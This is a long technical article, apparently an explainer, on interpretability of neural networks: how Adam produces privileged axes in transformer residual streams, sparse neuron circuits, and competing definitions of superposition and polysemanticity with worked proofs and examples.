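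To measure the effect without a cut-off, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a list lie much further from the average than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of their average square. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector with all its weight on one of 1,280 coordinates would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of many random directions, look like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

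They then tested possible causes one by one:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotated axes alike. The extreme values remained.
- They rotated the weights of the finished model. Its loss, about 3.02, barely changed, which means that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic didn't tie the model to its original axes.
- They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It learned as well as before. The stream now had a kurtosis of 3, but the extreme values appeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their computations.
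- They gave every reading and writing operation its own rotation. The model again learned equally well, and the extreme values almost disappeared.

So the special axes arise in training when all the blocks share a set of coordinates, but the model doesn't need these axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed them to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's weights. Adam divides each weight's adjustment by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. A weight's gradient is how strongly the loss responds to changes in that weight.

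A small example shows how this favours some axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, whichever axes one uses. Adam's first step equalises the two sizes, so it is proportional to (1, 1). If one rotates the axes by 45°, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step in the new coordinates is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotated back, this step is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. Like a ReLU, Adam does not commute with rotation, but it acts during training rather than in the finished network.

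Later experiments support the diagnosis. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value, while with gradient descent it stayed at about that value. Both runs reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed roughly 16 times as many steps, so poorer training doesn't explain the difference. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, obtained a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, which removed the extreme values without making the model worse. According to *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024),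 raising a constant in Adam's formula also shrinks the extreme values, because it weakens the separate rescaling of each weight.

The explanation may not apply equally to every current model. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, pretrained it with a variant of Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once, rather than weight by weight, along directions it computes from the gradients. Its steps rotate with the gradients, so it should favour the coordinate axes less than Adam does. But developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and these write directly to the residual stream.

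Special coordinates in the stream are weaker evidence of alignment than the detectors in AlexNet. They show that training treats some axes differently, but not that each of those axes carries one interpretable feature. Kaul and colleagues suspected that the extreme coordinates were meaningless by-products, because the same ones stood out on every input. But *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that they help models predict common words. A coordinate can therefore be useful to the model without representing any specific property of the text.

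Kurtosis also doesn't measure how many features are in the stream. The random rotation lowered it to 3 without changing the angles between feature directions. Streams with 500 and 50,000 features in random directions could both have a kurtosis of 3.

### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest recent evidence that MLP neurons are useful axes comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is enough to produce some behaviour. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They scored every unit by its estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units, fixed all the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.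 In a second test, they fixed the chosen units instead, to see whether the preference disappeared.

The experiment compared several kinds of unit, including the activations and outputs of the same MLP block. The activations are the neuron values just after the nonlinearity, and the outputs are what the block adds to the residual stream. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs. Two Gemma 2 models showed the same pattern. Only a linear map separates activations from outputs, but Arora and colleagues suggest that the circuits differ in size because the nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the activations.

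The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the axes. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons but writes to a stream of 4,096 coordinates, so the two sets of units differ in number as well as orientation. The highest-scoring output coordinates also clustered in the last two layers, while the neurons were spread through the model. A cleaner test would be to rotate the activations at random and look for circuits again, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet's detectors.

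Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits when influence was estimated with a standard method, but the difference disappeared with RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the choice of verb almost perfectly (the same neuron at two word positions counts as two). At least for this task, the result weakens a common reason for training SAEs, the belief that neurons are too mixed to yield small circuits.

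Changing a single neuron could also have a large and intelligible effect. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

Neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. One neuron in the agreement circuit has positive values at the end of English phrases that join two names and negative values on plural forms in languages such as German and Ukrainian. The size of a circuit also doesn't limit the number of features in the model. The 200 units are only those that matter for choosing a verb, and the same neurons may help represent other features in other tasks. A model with more features than neurons could have a small circuit for every task if each task used only a few features.

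## Superposition: three criteria for crowded feature directions

Superposition is a claim about a layer's feature directions, but researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Excess count: there are more feature directions than dimensions, so d is greater than m.
- Linear dependence: at least one feature direction is a weighted sum of the others.
- Overlap with recovery: feature directions are not perpendicular, yet one decoder can still read each feature's value from the activation vector.

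Superposition usually means excess count. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) all use the term this way.

Elhage and colleagues also use it in prose, but they formally define a linear representation as exhibiting superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, meaning that the feature directions are linearly dependent. In their plots, they colour a feature as "in superposition" if its direction is not perpendicular to the others, which tests for overlap but not recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for SAEs, also uses overlap alone. It averages each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other direction and treats an average of zero as no superposition.

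### From excess count to overlap

If no feature direction is zero, excess count implies linear dependence, and linear dependence implies that some pair overlaps.

An m-dimensional space has room for at most m independent directions. If d is greater than m, there must therefore be weights c₁, …, c_d, not all zero, for which

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_d w_d = Wc = 0

If Wc = 0 for some nonzero list c, then WᵀWc = 0 too, so WᵀW has no inverse. Conversely, if WᵀWc = 0, then the squared length of Wc, which is cᵀWᵀWc, is zero, so Wc = 0. Elhage and colleagues' test therefore detects exactly the cases of linear dependence.

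Now suppose that the directions are linearly dependent but all perpendicular. Taking the inner product of both sides of the equation with w₁ removes every term except the first and leaves c₁‖w₁‖² = 0. Since w₁ is not zero, c₁ = 0. The same argument shows that every other weight is zero, which contradicts the assumption that the weights are not all zero. So if the directions are linearly dependent, at least one pair must overlap.

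Neither step works in reverse, as the two middle rows of this table show.

| Feature directions | Some pair overlaps | Linearly dependent | More directions than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | no | no | no |
| (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | yes | yes | yes |

The second row has two directions at 60° in a plane. They overlap but, like the sheared pair earlier, have probes that recover both features exactly: (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15). By the measure in *SynthSAEBench*, this pair would have a superposition score of 0.5, although two dimensions are enough for each feature to have its own.

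The third row has three directions in one plane of a three-dimensional space. The third direction is the sum of the first two, so feature 3 alone produces the same activation vector as features 1 and 2 together, even though the layer has an unused dimension. Linear dependence can therefore come from a poor arrangement of directions as well as from too few dimensions.

The condition that no direction is zero matters in practice. Elhage and colleagues' example of a network without superposition receives 20 features and has five dimensions. It keeps the five most important features at right angles and drops the other 15, whose directions are zero. Its Gram matrix has five ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it is not invertible. The network would have superposition under their formal definition, if applied to all 20 columns, and under a simple count of columns. Both criteria give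 the intended answer only after we remove the features that the layer doesn't represent.

### Why recovery belongs in the definition

If we arbitrarily label 1,000 evenly spaced directions in a plane as feature directions, they meet the criteria of excess count, linear dependence and overlap. But meeting these criteria doesn't show whether two neurons can store 1,000 features in any useful sense.

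Prieto and colleagues therefore require the features to be recoverable. They measure recovery by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error in reading the feature) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect reading has an R² of 1, while always guessing the feature's average gives 0. A set of features is in superposition by their definition if it meets two conditions:

1. Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
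2. A single decoder reads every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition in their survey.

The 1,000 arrows can fail the second condition. Each arrow has an exact opposite, so the features on opposite arrows cancel when they are equally strong. Suppose every feature is independently present half the time, with a value of 1. In half of all cases, the two features in an opposite pair are either both present or both absent, and no decoder can distinguish these two cases. This alone caps R² at 0.5 for every feature.

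The second condition allows any decoder, which makes it easy to meet with yes-or-no features. A single neuron can store three of them along the directions 1, 2 and 4. A value of 5 can then only mean 4 + 1, so the first and third features are present. With unlimited precision, one neuron could hold any number of features this way, but real activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each coordinate lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, m neurons can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. A claim of recovery therefore needs to specify the decoder, the inputs and the tolerance.

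A layer's stored features can overlap and be recoverable without outnumbering its dimensions. The definition applies to a chosen set of features, which can contain fewer features than the layer has dimensions. If a layer with two dimensions stores two features at 60° and drops a third, the stored pair meets both conditions, with an R² of 1. Shi and colleagues recognise this and use a separate measure to count recoverable features per dimension.

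Excess count does not imply overlap with recovery either, even if recovery is perfect. Three directions at 120° in a plane, plus a fourth perpendicular to that plane, give four features in three dimensions. The fourth overlaps with none of the others, so the full set fails the first condition. The usual superposition hypothesis, that networks store more usable features than they have dimensions, requires both a count above m and recovery.

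### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example with both is an antipodal pair, two features in opposite directions along a line. In one dimension, W = [1, −1] and h = f₁ − f₂. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks often stored features in such pairs.

Shi and colleagues calculate how well different decoders read the pair. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h), while the best linear decoder reads feature 1 as p + h/2. With p = 0.1, the possibilities are:

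| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ and f₂ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 |
| Only 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 |
| Only 2 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.4 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in 100 inputs. Its mean squared error for each feature is therefore 0.01. Each feature has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.09, or about 0.89.

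The linear decoder is slightly wrong on every input. Its mean squared error is 0.045, half the feature's variance, so R² is 0.5. Making the features rarer doesn't raise R², because half the variance of h always comes from the other feature. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which rises to 0.99 when p is 0.01.

Whether the pair counts as in superposition depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the pair narrowly fails to qualify at p = 0.1 but qualifies when p is 1/11 or less. Even the best possible decoder, which would assign each feature a 1.2 per cent chance of being present when h = 0, would only raise R² at p = 0.1 from 0.889 to 0.890.

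A single ReLU per feature recovers most of what linear probes miss in this layer. A researcher who used only linear probes, and got an R² of 0.5, could therefore underestimate how well the layer represents these features.

### Three features in two dimensions

With three directions at 120° to each other in a plane, each feature's reading is its own value minus half the sum of the other two values, as before. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this arrangement with amounts of red, green and blue. The table shows two ways to turn the three readings into feature values. One applies a ReLU to each reading, and the other subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides the results by 1.5.

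| True values | Readings | After a ReLU | After subtracting the lowest and dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, ⅔, ⅔) | (⅓, −⅙, −⅙) | (⅓, 0, 0) | (⅓, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the reading is exact, whatever the feature's strength. When two are equally active, the reading identifies the right features but halves their values. The second decoder recovers both the features and their values for any input with at most two active features.

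No decoder can recover the features in the last two rows, because different feature values land on the same point. In the third row, a salmon colour lands on the same point as a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0). In the fourth, three equally active features cancel, giving the same point as no active features. Recovery therefore also depends on which combinations of features occur, even when the directions are as far apart as possible.

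Ivanitskiy and colleagues require only that a decoder identify which features are active. By this standard, the ReLU succeeds on (1, 1, 0), although its values are wrong by half. Prieto and colleagues' R² would penalise that error, so the two criteria can give different answers about whether the same decoder has recovered the features.

### How sparsity pays for interference

Storing an extra feature is worthwhile if the error it removes exceeds the interference it adds. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) works this out for a layer that already stores m features at right angles and adds one more, opposite to an existing feature. If active features always have the value 1, the calculation reduces to this:

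- Without the extra feature, the best the layer can do is guess its average, which leaves an error of p − p². Storing the feature removes this error.
- When both members of the antipodal pair are active, the decoder misses both. This happens with probability p² and adds an error of 2p².

At p = 0.1, the layer removes an error of 0.09 and adds 0.02. At p = 0.01, it removes 0.0099 and adds 0.0002. The error removed shrinks roughly in proportion to p and the error added shrinks in proportion to p², so the ratio of error removed to error added grows as features become rarer. The two are equal at p = ⅓. Shi and colleagues put this point at ½ because they compare the pair with a decoder that always treats the dropped feature as absent, which is a worse guess than the feature's average.

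The calculation relies on the ReLU. Without it, feature 1 alone would produce a false reading of −1 for feature 2, so interference would occur whenever either feature was active. The loss from interference would then shrink no faster than the benefit. Elhage and colleagues therefore conclude that their linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

Removing positive interference takes an additional step. For very sparse features, their network learned directions that form a pentagon. If all the directions have length 1, the inner products are 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. When one feature is active with value 1, a ReLU removes the readings of −0.81 but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes those as well. It also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but the network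 can restore it by rescaling.

In larger layers, several features are active at once. Suppose at most k of d features are active on any input. Garg and colleagues prove that if one fixed set of linear probes must read the features from every such combination, the layer's width has to grow almost as fast as k². A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features that explains the activation vector needs a width proportional only to k log(d/k), given suitable feature directions.

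Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, keeps the decoder linear but relaxes the guarantee. If the directions are random and the probes only need to work with high probability for a given set of active features, a width proportional to k log d is enough. The quadratic width requirement comes from rare combinations of active features in which many small overlaps push the same reading in the same direction.

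### The least possible overlap

Sparsity can make overlap cheap, but no arrangement can remove it if d is greater than m. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products satisfy

sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ d(d − m)/m

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. The eigenvalues add up to d, because the diagonal contains d ones, and at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. This sum is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m, which gives d²/m. Subtracting the d contributed by the diagonal entries leaves d(d − m)/m.

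For five directions in two dimensions, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the regular pentagon reaches it. Each direction has a squared inner product of 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and 0.655 with each of the other two directions. These add up to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five. The three directions at 120° also reach their minimum of 1.5, as does the antipodal pair with 2.

The bound limits only the total, so individual pairs of features can still overlap heavily. Four features in a plane can reach the minimum of 4 by forming two antipodal pairs at right angles, where each feature overlaps completely with one other and not at all with the remaining two. The directions must also have length 1. Otherwise, shrinking them would make every inner product tiny without making the features easier to tell apart.

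A layer can be close to the minimum without having learned an efficient arrangement. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied a related minimum, for the interference that remains when each feature has its best linear probe. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of it. All 40 matrices from released SAEs and a trained model were further away, by 0.6 to 20 per cent.

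### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature to the chosen tolerance, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. At p = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, the antipodal pair is in non-linear superposition.

Shi and colleagues show that when d uncorrelated features with equal variance share m dimensions, even the best linear decoder leaves a total error of at least d − m times one feature's variance. The average R² therefore cannot exceed m/d, which is ½ for the antipodal pair, ⅔ for the three directions at 120° and ⅖ for the pentagon. Reading each feature of the pentagon along its own direction produces a total error of 7.5 times one feature's variance, more than the 5 times produced by guessing each feature's average.

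Correlations can lift this limit. If f₃ always equals f₁ + f₂, the three features vary in only two independent ways, and a linear decoder can recover all of them from two suitable neurons. More generally, a linear decoder can recover d features exactly from m dimensions if the features vary in no more than m independent ways.

Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in a network that compressed lists of which common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. No two of the directions for the twelve months were perpendicular, but a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they count as in linear superposition. But twelve directions would fit easily into the network's 1,000 dimensions, so the months alone are not a case of excess count.

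In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Together, these words outnumber the dimensions by more than five to one. The threshold of 0.5 was lenient, since even the linear decoder for the antipodal pair would reach it.

Overlap between features sometimes helped the network recover them. It recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its recovery. The usual account, which treats contributions from other features as noise for a ReLU to remove, is therefore incomplete for correlated features.

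"Linear" can also mean different things in different papers. Suppose 100,000 features have random directions of length 1 in a layer of 1,000 neurons, and ten are active on each input, each with a value of 1. The squared inner product of two random directions averages 1/1,000, so ten active features produce a typical error of about 0.1 in each reading. Readings cluster around 1 for active features and around 0 for inactive ones, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them with few errors.

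Vompa would call these features linearly accessible, because each reading is usually within a fixed distance of the true value. But each feature is active on only one input in 10,000, so its variance is about 0.0001. The linear readings have a mean squared error of 0.01, which gives an R² of about −99. The cut-off makes the decoder nonlinear and raises R² to about 0.997 if the errors follow a bell curve. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, the same features would be in non-linear superposition.

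## How far each notion depends on the basis

Polysemanticity concerns the rows of W, while all three criteria for superposition concern its columns. A short proof connects the two by showing when a change of axes can give every coordinate a single feature, and why none can if the layer has more features than dimensions.

### When new axes can separate the features

Here, a set of axes is fully monosemantic if each coordinate responds to at most one feature, so every row of W has at most one nonzero entry. Any nonzero weight counts as a response, and W includes only features that the layer represents, so no column is zero.

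The inner product of two feature directions, wᵢ and wⱼ, is the sum of WₖᵢWₖⱼ over all neurons k. If the axes are fully monosemantic, every term is zero, because no neuron has a nonzero weight for both features. The directions are therefore perpendicular, and nonzero perpendicular directions are linearly independent. Two results follow:

- A rotation can make the axes fully monosemantic exactly when the feature directions are perpendicular.
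- An invertible linear map can do so exactly when the feature directions are linearly independent.

If a rotation Q succeeds, the columns of QW are perpendicular. The columns of W are then perpendicular too, because a rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. Conversely, if the columns of W are perpendicular, we can construct Q by rescaling each column to length 1, adding perpendicular unit vectors until there are m vectors in total, and using them as the rows of Q. Then Qwᵢ has ‖wᵢ‖ in position i and zeros elsewhere.

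If an invertible map A sends each wᵢ to its own axis, the columns of AW are independent. Since A⁻¹ preserves independence, the columns of W are independent too. Conversely, if the columns of W are independent, we can extend them to a set of m independent vectors. If B is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then A = B⁻¹ sends each wᵢ to its own axis.

The earlier pair at 60°, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), is an intermediate case between the two results. No rotation can put the features on separate axes, because rotation keeps the angle between them at 60°. But the linear map with rows (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15) does, sending w₁ to (1, 0) and w₂ to (0, 1). Its rows are the same two linear probes that read the features exactly, so separating the features onto axes is the same operation as reading them with those probes.

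So if feature directions overlap, some polysemanticity remains after any rotation, and if they are linearly dependent, some remains after any invertible map. Elhage and colleagues test whether WᵀW has an inverse. Once the dropped features are removed from W, it has no inverse exactly when the remaining feature directions are linearly dependent.

Superposition by excess count, where there are more feature directions than neurons, is a kind of polysemanticity that no linear change of axes removes. Each of the d directions has a nonzero weight on at least one neuron, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two directions must share a neuron. The argument doesn't rely on tiny weights, because two features must still share a neuron even if we assign each feature only to the neuron where its weight is largest.

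The argument shows that features share a neuron, but not that those features are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls a neuron "faceted" if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and reserves "polysemantic" for mixtures such as dice and poetry. In a layer with 2,000 features and 1,000 neurons, each neuron could in principle respond to two closely related features. To guarantee polysemanticity, the layer needs more mutually unrelated features than neurons.

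The argument also shows only that at least one neuron must be polysemantic. If 1,000 neurons carry 5,000 features, some neuron must carry at least five, but 999 neurons could carry one each and the last could carry the other 4,001. Nobody expects a trained network to look like this, but the possibility means that the share of polysemantic neurons doesn't determine the number of features.

### What each change of coordinates preserves

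| | Reordering or sign flips | Rescaling neurons separately | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of polysemantic neurons | same | same | can change | can change |
| Whether two directions overlap | same | can change | same | can change |
| Linear dependence | same | same | same | same |
| Excess count | same | same | same | same |
| Best possible R² for reading a feature | same | same | same | same |

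The last row holds because a decoder can begin by undoing the map. So in the definition of superposition used by Prieto and colleagues, overlap with recovery, only the overlap condition depends on the coordinates. The pair at 60° is in superposition by that definition, but no longer is after the map that makes the directions perpendicular, even though a decoder can read exactly as much as before.

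The rescaling column complicates the usual summary that polysemanticity depends on the axes and superposition doesn't. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first neuron's value doubles, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with an inner product of 3. A ReLU layer allows this change without altering the function the network computes. Two versions of a network that differ only in this way have the same number of polysemantic neurons, but two feature directions can overlap in one version and be perpendicular in the other. Polysemanticity is therefore better regarded as a property of the network in a ReLU layer, and superposition in a residual stream whose architecture permits every rotation.

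Yao and colleagues require that a measurement stay the same when the model is only redescribed. This requirement is hardest to meet for angles inside attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. An attention head compares a query vector q from one word with a key vector k from another by taking qᵀk. If every query changes to Λq and every key to (Λᵀ)⁻¹k, for any invertible Λ, these products stay the same, but the angles between keys can change almost arbitrarily. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to the cosines between them. It could discard different words in two equivalent versions of the same model. Many models encode word positions by rotating queries and keys, which reduces the freedom to choose Λ but doesn't remove it. Linear dependence and excess count remain well defined for keys, but overlap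 does not.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about the model people use. They reply that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the same angles recur across training runs.

### Overlap needs an inner product

Any symmetric matrix M for which xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x defines an inner product, ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, and M = I gives the ordinary one. Each such M equals AᵀA for some invertible A, so choosing M has the same effect as applying A and then using the ordinary inner product. The results above therefore mean that some inner product makes a set of directions mutually perpendicular exactly when the directions are linearly independent.

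A small angle between two feature directions does not by itself prevent linear probes from reading both features exactly. For example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 0.1) are less than 6° apart, but the probes (1, −10) and (0, 10) read both features exactly. Feature 1's probe is 84° away from the direction along which the layer writes feature 1. Garg and colleagues prove that such cases can be made arbitrarily extreme, with different features written in almost the same direction. These cases require long probes, which here multiply any noise in the second neuron by ten. Garg and colleagues also show that if the directions and the probes must all have lengths close to 1, each probe has to lie close to its feature's direction and different features' directions have to be nearly perpendicular. But length, like angle, depends on the inner product.

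Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product suits a language model. They looked at the model's last step, which uses a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λᵀγ). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves these probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product. A transformer's normalisation rules out many choices of A, but it doesn't ensure that perpendicular directions have unrelated meanings.

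Park and colleagues proposed using the meanings of concepts to choose the inner product. Their causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. English-or-French and male-or-female are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not. To find this inner product without listing all concepts, they assumed that separable concepts are nearly independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, knowing that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a woman.

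This assumption narrows the choice of M but still leaves m numbers free in m dimensions, because M has m(m + 1)/2 free entries and making m concepts mutually perpendicular imposes only m(m − 1)/2 conditions. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these numbers and took the simplest option, in which M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this M is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means applying a linear map that makes them vary equally in all directions.

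They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, estimating each concept's direction from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions mostly fell into groups with related meanings, such as concepts about verbs. They also used the inner product to convert a concept's direction among the word vectors into one they could add to λ. Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

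The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and its sequel, repeated the sequel's analysis with categories that should not have shown the pattern. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The pattern also appeared with categories of random nouns ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and with word vectors from an untrained model. The critique explains this by the same removability result. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories would then show the pattern. Real models have more words than dimensions, but random directions in 2,000 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

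But whitening can't be the whole explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found similar geometry in Gemma 2B with and without whitening, and traced the pattern to which words appear together in text. If so, the pattern is real but needn't serve any purpose in the model's computation. If the causal inner product captures meaning, it should also help to match a model's representations across languages. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested this in 17 models and four language pairs, and found that the directions singled out by the inner product brought no measurable improvement.

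So no one has yet shown that any particular inner product is special for language models. Whether two features overlap depends on both the features and the inner product, which is usually the ordinary one by default.

### Superposition with every feature on one neuron

In its appendix, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* adds the term distributed representation for a feature whose direction lies along no single axis. Such a feature can be distributed over two neurons or over all of them. The paper calls polysemanticity and distributed representation local notions, because researchers can establish the first by studying one neuron and the second by studying one feature. Superposition is global, because showing it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons.

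Features can be in superposition even when each is represented by a single neuron, although people often assume that superposition spreads features over several neurons. In the appendix's example, each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, so 200 features share 100 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' scheme does not cover this case. They list properties from weaker to stricter, with "no superposition" followed by "basis-aligned", which means that every feature direction lies along an axis. The 200 features are basis-aligned but still in superposition. To keep the order, the scheme would have to add that no two features share an axis.

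In this example the two features on a neuron have the same direction, so no decoder given only these 100 neurons can distinguish them. The model needs information from elsewhere about whether the text is code or a novel, and the assumption in the appendix is that the residual stream carries it. If the layer had two more neurons, one with the value 1 for code and one with the value 1 for novels, there would be 202 features in 102 dimensions. A decoder could then recover a Python feature by subtracting a large multiple of the novel neuron from the shared neuron and applying a ReLU, which leaves the value unchanged in code and gives zero in a novel. Whether the features are recoverable thus depends on which neurons one counts as part of the layer. As noted in the appendix, one could also call these features distributed, each over its own neuron and the context.

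The appendix also distinguishes representational from computational superposition, which differ in how they depend on the basis. In representational superposition, the model has already computed the features and stores them in fewer dimensions, as in the residual stream. Interference then depends only on inner products, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. In computational superposition, a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Its nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so interference depends on the axes as well as the angles between features. The appendix describes this kind as less well understood.

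### Twelve months or one circle

Excess count does not depend on the choice of activation axes, but it compares m with d, and d depends on what one takes to be a feature.

The equation h = Wf doesn't uniquely determine the features. Yao and colleagues point out that replacing W with WB and f with B⁻¹f, for any invertible B, gives the same activation vectors from different features. Requiring the feature values to be sparse removes most of this freedom but still leaves open how many features there are.

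Suppose that a layer places the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle, with January at (1, 0), February 30° further on and March at (0.5, 0.87). One description treats each month as a feature that is either present or absent, with its own direction in the two-dimensional space. These directions overlap, are linearly dependent and outnumber the dimensions. If exactly one month is active at a time, projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for the correct month and at most 0.87 for the others, so the method used for the pentagon, with 0.87 as the amount subtracted, recovers the month exactly. (If all months are equally common, the best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.18.) Under this description, the months therefore satisfy every criterion for superposition.

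The other description has one feature, the time of year, whose value is a point on the circle. This feature needs two dimensions, and two are available. For March, the first description sets the "March" feature to 1 and the other eleven to 0, while the second sets the time of year to (0.5, 0.87). Both describe the same activation vector, so every measurement of it is the same.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a criterion for whether a multi-dimensional feature can be split into smaller ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. They restated the superposition hypothesis for irreducible features, each with its own small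 subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. By clustering the directions of SAEs, they found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their method relies on the SAE learning many entries around each circle, which inflates the feature count. The SAE is likely to do this because, although two entries would be enough to span the circle's plane, both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

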